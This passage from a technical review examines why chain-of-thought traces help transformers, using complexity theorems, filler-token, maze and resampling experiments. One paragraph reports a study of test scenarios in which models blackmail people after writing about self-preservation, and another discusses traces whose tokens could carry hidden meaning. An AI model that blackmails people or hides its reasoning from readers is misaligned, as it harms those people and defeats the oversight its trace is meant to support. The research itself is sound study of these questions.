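- P/poly contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can solve, even if every input length needs its own unrelated circuit.

Each class contains the ones above it if, for each of the first three, one procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and L is smaller than P, but nobody has proved either.

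Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write $t(n)$ for the number of tokens a transformer may produce before answering, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems it can then solve. They prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing about $t$ tokens. The right side gives an upper limit: a Turing machine with about $t + \log n$ cells of memory can do anything a transformer can do with $t$ tokens.

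*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real models do. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow slowly with the length of the text. Both papers reach the same main result, that a very short trace adds little and a long one adds a lot.

| Tokens written before the answer | Merrill and Sabharwal, growing precision | Li and colleagues, fixed precision |
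|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Nothing outside AC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside L | Nothing outside AC⁰ |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, and some limits on what else | Everything that circuits with about $n$ gates can solve, including all regular languages |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 10. In the fixed-precision case, a trace this short adds nothing because a shallow circuit can try every possible trace in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. If each token is a 0 or a 1, for example, ten tokens allow only 1,024 traces. A trace of 1,000 tokens has far too many possibilities to try this way. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. A trace about as long as the input lets the model simulate any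 finite automaton, and one that grows with $n^2$ lets it decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

In their proof for long traces, Li and colleagues number the gates of an arbitrary circuit and have the transformer write one token per gate. The position encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands in the sequence, also stores the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. At each step, attention fetches the two input values, the small network computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or 1. That result is now part of the input, so later gates can use it without extra layers, and a transformer with a few layers can evaluate a circuit of any depth.

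These results rest on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use attention that weights some positions equally and ignores the rest, whereas real models use graded weights. They also need a slightly generalised normalisation step, and each position must attend only to earlier ones, not to itself. The upper bounds hold with or without these changes. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for every input length, so their result involves P/poly, not P. With growing precision, the claim that a model without a trace can't follow every automaton also depends on the unproved belief that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. With fixed precision, the gap between no trace and a long one doesn't depend on an unproved belief, because theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than P/poly.

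Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and works out their combined effect. Without a trace, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that wrote each partial result could solve the task well. To test whether the partial results helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers trained another group to predict the same results while reading the input, without being able to read them back. On this task and two others that seem to need sequential work, the models that could read their own results did better, especially when they had few layers. A model with a trace needed only one layer to repeatedly square a number modulo a prime.

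The fourth task was addition modulo 7, which a shallow network can do in parallel. As the theory predicts, shallow models did fairly well on it without a trace, although a trace still helped on long inputs. This is good evidence that written results can make up for missing layers. But the researchers designed the correct trace for each problem and trained the models to reproduce it, whereas a deployed reasoning model has to develop useful traces through reinforcement learning.

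The argument from sequential computation also doesn't explain why the steps should be words. A looped transformer passes its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such a model can do every deterministic computation that a trace makes possible, in the same number of iterations, and that it can do strictly more when the number of iterations is only logarithmic. If sequential depth were all that mattered, developers could get the benefit without a written trace.

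### Joining facts learnt separately

A trace can also improve the answer to a question that needs hardly any computation. "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes two steps, which should fit within a large model's layers. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses this example to argue that the benefit comes from the structure of the training data. Wikipedia's page on a country names its capital, and its page on a city describes the climate, but the country's page rarely describes the capital's climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has learnt well, instead of one that is rare in its training data.

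In terms of probability, let $A$ be what the model knows, $C$ what it wants to know, and $B$ a fact that connects them. If $A$ tells us nothing more about $C$ once we know $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose three yes-or-no facts form a chain in which $B$ matches $A$ 90% of the time and $C$ matches $B$ 90% of the time. If $A$ is "yes", the chance that $C$ is also "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues prove that an idealised model trained only on neighbouring pairs in such a chain, and slightly biased towards even odds, estimates this chance more accurately by going through $B$ than directly. Its direct estimate is 0.5 because it was never trained on $A$ and $C$ together. Its estimates for neighbouring pairs are slightly too close to 0.5, say 0.86 instead of 0.9, so going through $B$ gives 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76.

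To test whether this happens in a trained transformer, the researchers created ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which randomly chosen variables influenced each other. They trained a separate ten-layer model on a million samples from each network. Each sample showed only a small neighbourhood of linked variables, and the researchers withheld 25 strongly related pairs, so the two variables in a pair never appeared together. They then asked the models to estimate one variable in a withheld pair from the other, either directly or after generating values for other variables.

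Generating intermediate values made the estimates much more accurate, and the models chose useful ones without help. About 70% of their traces included enough of the right variables to capture the whole influence of one variable in the pair on the other. The models did almost as well as those that the researchers had told which variables to go through. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. The trace also didn't help much when training samples had shown nearly all the variables together, or when the neighbourhoods had grouped variables that didn't influence one another, which left the model with no reliable steps to combine. Direct estimates were already nearly perfect for strongly related pairs that had appeared together in local samples.

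The controls make this a convincing demonstration for the artificial networks, but it is harder to apply to deployed models because the researchers averaged over ten traces for each estimate, while a user normally gets an answer based on one. With only a few traces the error was high, because one unlucky intermediate value can distort the final estimate. Prystawski and colleagues also say that their results apply mainly to models that write steps without having seen worked examples, and that richer problems may need more expressive ways of reasoning.

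### Replacing a large choice with small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing one of $N$ possible answers. With more answers to choose from, a model has fewer training examples of each and has to draw finer distinctions between them. They argue that the error in choosing among $m$ options grows roughly as

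$$E \propto m^{2/d} D^{-1/d}$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. If the model reaches its answer through $n$ smaller choices with $m_1, \dots, m_n$ options, the errors add up instead:

$$E_{\text{steps}} \lesssim c\,D^{-1/d} \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}, \qquad m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n = N$$

Here $c$ is a constant. The trace helps when the sum is smaller than $N^{2/d}$, the corresponding figure for a direct answer. For a given $N$, it helps most when every step has the same number of options, ideally $e^{d/2}$.

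The formula also predicts that a trace can be too long. With $d = 2$ and 1,000 possible answers, it gives these values, leaving out the constant and the factor for training data:

| Number of steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 7 | about 2.7 | about 19 |
| 30 | about 1.3 | about 38 |
| 100 | about 1.1 | about 107 |

The fractional options are averages, because several routes in a long trace can lead to the same answer. The error falls steeply at first, reaches its minimum at about seven steps and then rises, because each extra step adds a chance of a mistake. This resembles the results for effort settings. The theory also predicts that more capable models need fewer steps.

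The mathematics is less secure than it looks in the table. Nadgir and colleagues derive upper limits on the error, then compare these limits as if they were the actual errors. To support the scaling rule, they trained an image classifier to sort the same pictures into different numbers of groups, and the error rose as a power of the number of groups. The fit implies about 6.5 dimensions, which they describe as close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, but it is below that range.

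Their small transformers behaved as predicted on artificial logic problems, with long traces hurting when each step had few options and helping when it had many. The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 mathematics problems with five different instructions, from showing only the important steps to checking everything twice. Errors were usually lowest at intermediate lengths. But the instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how much, so length may not have caused the difference. On competition problems, they also grouped the questions to make the pattern clearest, and the hardest group still showed no clear best length. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't settle whether an optimal length exists.

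The calculation also assumes that the model can already recognise the plausible next steps and errs only in choosing among them. This assumption is more reasonable for arithmetic than for problems where the hard part is finding an approach.

### Trying, checking and backing up

None of these calculations includes the model trying something, finding a mistake and starting again, which is what many readers notice first in a trace. Nadgir and colleagues mention such methods but leave them for future work, and say that a broader understanding of them is missing. The basic argument for them is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but it is easy to multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that they work.

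Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability $p$ of success, attempts are independent, and the model can always tell whether it has succeeded. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 67% after five attempts, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. The second ten attempts add much less than the first, so the search explanation also predicts diminishing returns. Accuracy also depends on the check. If it accepts every correct answer but also lets through one wrong answer in ten, the first answer it accepts is correct only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71% of the time, and more attempts can't raise that figure. Extended thinking should therefore help most where a model can check its work reliably, as in mathematics and code, and reach its limit sooner on questions of judgement.

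Checking is also valuable within a single attempt, because errors accumulate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong and any mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the model catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of success becomes

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

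At 1,000 steps, the model that checks is back to a 0.37 chance of success, while the one that doesn't check succeeds about four times in 100,000. Checking makes much longer traces worthwhile, but a model needs to check more reliably as its traces grow. To succeed nine times in ten over 1,000 steps, it would have to catch 99 errors in 100.

The figure of nine in ten is an illustration, and the calculation optimistically assumes that every correction works and that checking never introduces a mistake. It also assumes that errors are independent. A model that misreads the question will probably misread it again when it checks, and then even correct arithmetic will lead to a wrong answer. Still, the calculation may help explain why reinforcement learning makes checks and fresh starts more common.

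A passage that looks like checking may do nothing, because the model may write "let me verify" and then repeat its earlier result without recomputing it. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the second calculation could have changed the answer.

### Text as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) start from the same mechanism as the theorems and ask what it implies for someone reading the trace. Only the text carries information from one run of the model to the next. Software does cache internal vectors to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the tokens. In computing terms, the trace is the state of the process, meaning the information the next step needs.

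They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets the person can read the board and add one word. The sensible strategy is to write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out any mental arithmetic that won't be needed again. An outsider could easily misunderstand these notes.

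A state doesn't have to be a complete record of the work. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), where a fixed formula gives each new number from all the earlier ones. To compute 42, a program that writes out the sequence needs the numbers it has already written, but those numbers don't show the formula. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second.

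The tokens also don't have to mean what they appear to mean. A program could add 10 to every Catalan number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its trace would look wrong, but its final answer would be right. Similarly, a model running Euclid's algorithm could write 157 and 31 instead of 147 and 21, and still answer 21. Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a code for something else.

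This shows that a trace can be useful without being an explanation, but not that the traces of trained models are like this. Levy and colleagues do claim that traces are not faithful, based on other researchers' experiments. They also give a reason to expect the text in a trace to have its ordinary meaning in many cases. A model has learnt from huge amounts of text in which "147" means 147, and a private code would go against that training or take extra computation. They leave open whether language is special in this respect. They also see a conflict between using a trace to reach an answer and using it to explain the reasoning, since the text that best supports the next step may not best explain the last one. Nadgir and colleagues reach a similar view from their own theory, in which a trace needs the right structure of choices but doesn't have to be understandable to people.

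### Telling the explanations apart

If sequential computation accounts for most of the gain, a trace should help most on long calculations where each result depends on the last. Replacing the remainders in Euclid's algorithm with filler should remove the benefit, because the next division would lack the numbers it needs. If Prystawski and colleagues' account is right, traces should also help with short questions that connect topics rarely discussed together, but longer reasoning about unrelated topics shouldn't help. If the main benefit comes from search, it should be largest where answers are easy to check, and deleting the failed attempts from a finished trace should make little difference to the final answer.

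Experiments with filler and altered traces can test how a model uses its trace, which the theorems can't do. For example, an experimenter can paraphrase every step. If the answer stays the same, the model is probably using the ordinary meaning of the steps. If the answer changes even though the meaning hasn't, the model may depend on some other property of the tokens.

The theorems' positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but the proofs use parameters constructed by hand, and nothing guarantees that training will find them or anything similar. A trained model may instead use its trace to recall facts, to imitate the style of worked solutions, or for a mix of purposes that changes from line to line. It may also have computed the answer before it starts writing.

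The ceilings are more useful here because they apply however the developers trained the model. If a problem lies beyond what a transformer can do without a trace, a model that solves it at every length must be passing some of the computation through its tokens. But this result concerns inputs that grow without limit, so we can't use it to predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, real models have a maximum context length. We have no theorem for determining whether a model with dozens of layers needed its trace to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

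A person may be unable to follow a trace even when it certainly carries the computation. In Li and colleagues' proof, the trace is a string of 0s and 1s, each the output of a gate, and the answer depends on those outputs. To make sense of the string, a reader would need the list of gates and connections, which is in the model's parameters, not in the text.

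## Experiments on models: which part of the trace does the work

A reasoning model's longest traces often end in the most mistakes. This can happen even when thinking helps, because hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 10,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 50% right. Without a trace, it would have gotten 80% and 10% right. Thinking helped on both kinds of question, and more on the hard ones, yet accuracy is lower where the traces are longer. To learn what the trace contributes, an experimenter has to keep the question the same and change the trace or its length.

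### Length with the plan held fixed

Even on a single question, a model tends to write more in attempts that go badly. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) dealt with this by sampling each of 25 models many times on the same question, then pairing a short trace with one at least one and a half times as long that followed the same plan. Both traces were the model's own unedited output. Another language model judged whether the plans matched after reading the traces with their numbers masked. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. With the plan held fixed, the accuracy penalty for length fell to about zero.

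The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals, between the longer and shorter traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Because the results depend heavily on the judge, Wang and Reid repeated the matching with Claude Opus 4.8.

| Models | Qwen judge | Opus judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
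| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Extra length helped only the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller open-weight models on R1's outputs. It didn't help models that other groups had made from the same base model and teacher with the same recipe, so the gain seems specific to the weights DeepSeek released. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, extra length also helped some models without reasoning training, raising Mistral-7B's score by 7.9 points.

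Wang and Reid had a language model label what the additional text in the longer trace was doing, without knowing which trace had reached the right answer. Restating and elaborating were equally common whether the longer trace was right or wrong, but checking a result was more common when it was right. This is only a correlation, since nobody tested whether inserting a check would correct a failing trace, but it fits the idea that traces help partly by catching errors.

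The comparison also leaves out one of the main ways length might help, when a model writes a longer trace because it abandons a bad plan and tries another. By design, Wang and Reid's matching excludes pairs in which this happens, so their near-zero result applies only to writing more about the same approach.

A second experiment used concise and verbose rewrites of traces that kept the same facts, operations and intermediate values. Four models answered questions from eight benchmarks after reading one of the versions, with the numbers masked so that the models couldn't copy the answer. Models scored higher with the verbose version in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, under at least one of two methods for checking that the versions matched. The typical gain was 1 to 4 points, although many of the gains could be due to chance. A few effects were much larger. With the verbose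 version, OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points on a task about joining letters, while Qwen3-30B lost 20.6 points on one about tracking coin flips.

These gains measure how useful a fuller explanation is to read, which isn't the same as what a model gains by writing more. They also depended on which model wrote the explanation. On GSM8K, OLMo gained 0.6 points from verbose rewrites it wrote itself and 4.1 from rewrites by Qwen3-32B, though Qwen's were also longer. When Wang and Reid padded concise traces with fluent text containing no reasoning, accuracy stayed close to that of the concise traces in all six models tested. Explanations of about the same length with reasoning raised it by 2 to 25 points.

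### Filler tokens

Researchers have also replaced the trace with text that has no content, such as a row of dots. If the answer still improves, the words can't be the reason. Early results were mostly negative. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that dots didn't help a commercial model, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that small transformers can learn to use dots for computation, but only with training designed for the purpose.

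Larger models have since acquired the ability without such training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also contained a meaningless count ("1 2 3 ...") before the answer. Repeating the question had a similar effect. The test needed only a prompt and a way to stop the model from thinking, so Redwood, an AI safety organisation, could run it on a closed model.

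In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the same effect in open-weight models, whose internals they could also examine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 | 39 → 48 |
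| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 | 31 → 46 |

Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model whose normal trace the experimenters suppressed, could also write the filler itself. When the prompt included examples and an instruction not to reason in words, it complied in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it first counted to 25. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well. Scrambled sequences helped less, and very long filler eventually lowered accuracy. Filler placed before the question had no effect, because the computation at each token can use only what precedes it. The effect isn't universal even among large models, since Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and none on addition.

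The model stored information specific to the question at the dots and used it, so the dots did more than signal that the question deserved care. Brauer and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts. They copied the internal vectors at the dots from the first question to the second, without changing the visible text. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to about 11th among the candidate answers to the second question. In 13% of cases, the model gave the first question's answer outright.

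Brauer and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to vectors from its later layers, which shows what token those vectors would produce. In the two-fact task, the first fact appeared early in the dots, the second later, and their sum just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing.

Filler doesn't seem to do what a written trace does. With dots, the steps of the equation problem appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. We would expect this from the theory of sequential computation, because dots are the same whatever the model has computed. They therefore can't carry a result back to the first layer and only provide room for more parallel work.

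That may also be why Wang and Reid's padding helped so little. Their models already had written steps to read, and none was nearly as large as DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2. The benefit of filler is small compared with what hard problems require. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* found that, with no trace, Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the mathematics problems that would take a typical AIME entrant three and a half minutes. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, so the figure is rough. Still, a model that needs a trace for problems that take people much longer must be getting more from it than extra positions.

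### Small models and corrupted traces

Researchers at Arizona State University, among them Kambhampati, have asked whether a trace needs to be about the problem at all. Natural-language traces are hard to mark as right or wrong, so they trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

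$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps left to the goal. A line such as `close 3 4 c7 c12` records that the search has finished with the cell at column 3, row 4, seven steps from the start and an estimated twelve from the goal. A program can check every line like this.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models on correct traces of maze searches and another on traces swapped between mazes. The models trained on swapped traces learnt to write a plausible search of a different maze, then the right path through the maze they were given. They did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and better on kinds of maze absent from training. Models trained on correct traces did better than those trained on solutions alone, but they often found the right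 path after writing an invalid search. Reinforcement learning then made the answers more accurate without consistently making the traces more valid.

The irrelevant traces can't have helped by recording steps towards the solution. They may have served as filler, giving the model more positions to compute in, or changed what it learnt during training in some other way. Either way, the experiment is strong evidence that a model can benefit from a trace whose apparent meaning is unrelated to its answer.

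The maze experiment is much weaker evidence about the traces of large reasoning models. The maze models had never seen ordinary language, so they could learn what a line in a trace meant only from the maze data, and in the corrupted data it meant nothing. A large model has already learned the ordinary meanings of words. The maze models also imitated traces that the experimenters supplied. In a large reasoning model, reinforcement learning favours traces that lead to correct answers, which gives useful steps an advantage that the swapped traces never had.

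In *Performative Thinking?*, a companion experiment, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model writes more when a problem needs more work. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes and measured difficulty by the number of operations A\* needed. On new mazes of the same kind, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces were about as long as A\*'s. On mazes generated by quite different procedures, trace length had little to do with difficulty. They also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls, where it only had to walk to the goal. It solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

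Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how familiar a problem is, not how much computation it requires. This fairly describes their model, but that model fails on 95 of 100 empty grids. It has not learnt to handle them, so we can learn little from the length of its output there about how a competent model allocates effort. In large models, length does seem to follow difficulty to some extent, which is why the raw correlations are confounded. Their warning still matters for anyone who sees a progress indicator and takes a long wait as a sign of careful work.

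### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

Deleting a sentence from a trace seems an obvious way to find out whether it matters. The trouble is that the model may write the same thing again two lines later, or the edited text may be unlike anything it would normally produce. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model continue from many points in its own trace and compare where the continuations end up. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the DeepSeek distillations, on ten hard problems that it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence, the procedure was this:

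1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning, since the others amount to keeping the original.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that give answer $a$ when the sentence is replaced, and $q(a)$ is the share when it is present, its importance is

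$$I = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

$I$ is zero when the sentence makes no difference to the answers, and it grows as the answers with and without the sentence diverge. If 30% of continuations end in the right answer without the sentence and 80% with it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer, $I$ is about 0.58.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially works toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. From the sixth sentence to the twelfth, a growing share of continuations end in the wrong answer. In the thirteenth, the model turns to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and accuracy jumps. It calculates 419,430, gets 19 digits, flags the conflict with 20, rechecks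 its arithmetic and eventually finds the leading zero.

Most of the arithmetic comes after the thirteenth sentence, but by then the outcome is largely settled. Across the 20 traces, too, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that turned back, affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. Earlier researchers had used a cruder method that stops the model and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most, and the thirteenth sentence looks unimportant because the model hasn't yet done the proposed work.

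A calculation can be essential and still score near zero, because once the model has chosen a plan it will nearly always write that calculation. So I don't think these results mean that calculations matter little. Resampling finds the points where a trace could have gone another way. An experimenter would have to stop the model from using a piece of text to find out whether the computation depends on it.

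Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the later text changed. The effects correlated positively with those found by resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences close together. The researchers call their work preliminary and note that blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in its training.

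A reader of the binary problem's trace could probably spot the change of plan, but would need to sample hundreds of continuations to know that it mattered more than the other plans and doubts. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers shouldn't interpret a model from a single trace. They studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, some after writing about self-preservation. Resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, though most readers would take them for the motive.

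They also compared two ways of steering a trace. Inserting a sentence by hand had small and unstable effects on the model's decisions. They got better results by sampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the desired property and continuing from there. This casts some doubt on all experiments that use edited traces, including Wang and Reid's rewrites, because a weak effect may only mean that the model has trouble with text it didn't write.

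### When more thinking makes answers worse

The gains from writing out steps vary greatly with the task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combines results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, and finds large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, writing out steps made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The paper covered models prompted to work step by step. Later studies of reasoning models have found tasks where the trace seems to lower accuracy.

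*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. HiToM, the hardest of its three benchmarks, has questions such as "Where does Lily think Jacob thinks the pepper is?", with up to four levels of belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a model without reasoning, then for its reasoning counterpart.

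| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |

The Qwen rows are the cleanest comparisons because the weights are the same on both sides of the arrow. Gong and colleagues also varied how much the models thought. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Cutting off Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. Removing the multiple-choice options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. In the traces they read, models given options often looked for reasons to favour one and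 stopped following the story.

The limit on output length may explain some of these results. The researchers limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is around 2,000 tokens of English, so many of them may be traces that were cut off before reaching an answer. A cap on thinking would prevent that by forcing an answer in time, and so might anything else that shortens the trace, such as removing fifteen options. The results on ToMATO are harder to explain this way, because long failures were less common there and thinking still lowered every score. The losses were also smaller, and changing the effort setting made almost no difference on either ToMATO or ToMBench.

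Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to make longer reasoning backfire. One task states that you have an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but tended to apply a well-known solution when a question merely resembled a well-known problem. The results show that longer reasoning can backfire in closed models, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that would provoke it.

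A trace can also distract the model writing it. In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) interrupted models every 200 tokens as they wrote their traces. They inserted an instruction to stop and summarise, measured how much attention the model then paid to each earlier passage, and deleted the passages that received the least from its working memory. They then removed the instruction and let the model continue. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and from 52.6% to 55.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

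Most of the first gain comes from three small competition sets. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the rise from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2024 problems is three more correct answers. On MATH-500, the same model improved by only 0.2 points. The result probably shows that a model can lose much of its trace without harm, as the search explanation predicts for abandoned attempts.

### What reinforcement learning adds

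Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only help the model choose more reliably among the ways it already had. Researchers usually test this by giving a model $k$ attempts at each problem and measuring pass@$k$, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$ per attempt, pass@$k$ is again $1 - (1-p)^k$.

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 3% and the trained model 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50% because it never solves the second.

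*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, code and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had many. The paper concluded that the base models could already produce the successful traces, and that training made those traces more likely while narrowing the range of what the models try. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add something new.

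Other researchers have disputed both the measure and the conclusion. A base model given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that training had extended what models could do by that measure. The *ProRL* paper from Nvidia (2025) reports that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that solved problems their base model failed on every attempt. Both sides may be right about the models they tested, since a short training run can sharpen existing skills and a long one can build on the result.

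This distinction matters less in practice than it first seems, because a user gets one answer, and a solution that appears once in 100 attempts is of no use unless there is a way to identify it. But it does affect what we should expect to learn from traces. If training mostly selects among behaviours the base model already had, then the checks and fresh starts in a trace are behaviours that training made more frequent, and part of the benefit of extended thinking comes from the base model's training text.

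Training also seems to change how a model uses its trace. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. Bogdan and colleagues found some that concentrate on a few sentences of the trace, mostly those containing plans, doubts or checks. The concentration was stronger in the reasoning model than in its base model. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling other heads chosen at random.

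### What an experimenter needs

Almost all of these experiments depended on access that closed models don't offer.

| Experiment | What it requires | Carried out on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler before the answer | A prompt, and a way to turn thinking off | Yes, by Redwood Research |
| Change the amount of thinking | An effort setting | Yes, by Gong and colleagues |
| Match natural traces by plan | The raw text of many traces | No, Wang and Reid used open-weight models |
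| Resample from the middle of a trace | The raw text, and permission to continue from any point | No, Bogdan and colleagues used an open-weight model |
| Remove text during thinking, or read and transplant internal vectors | The parameters | No, Choi and colleagues and Brauer and colleagues used open-weight models |
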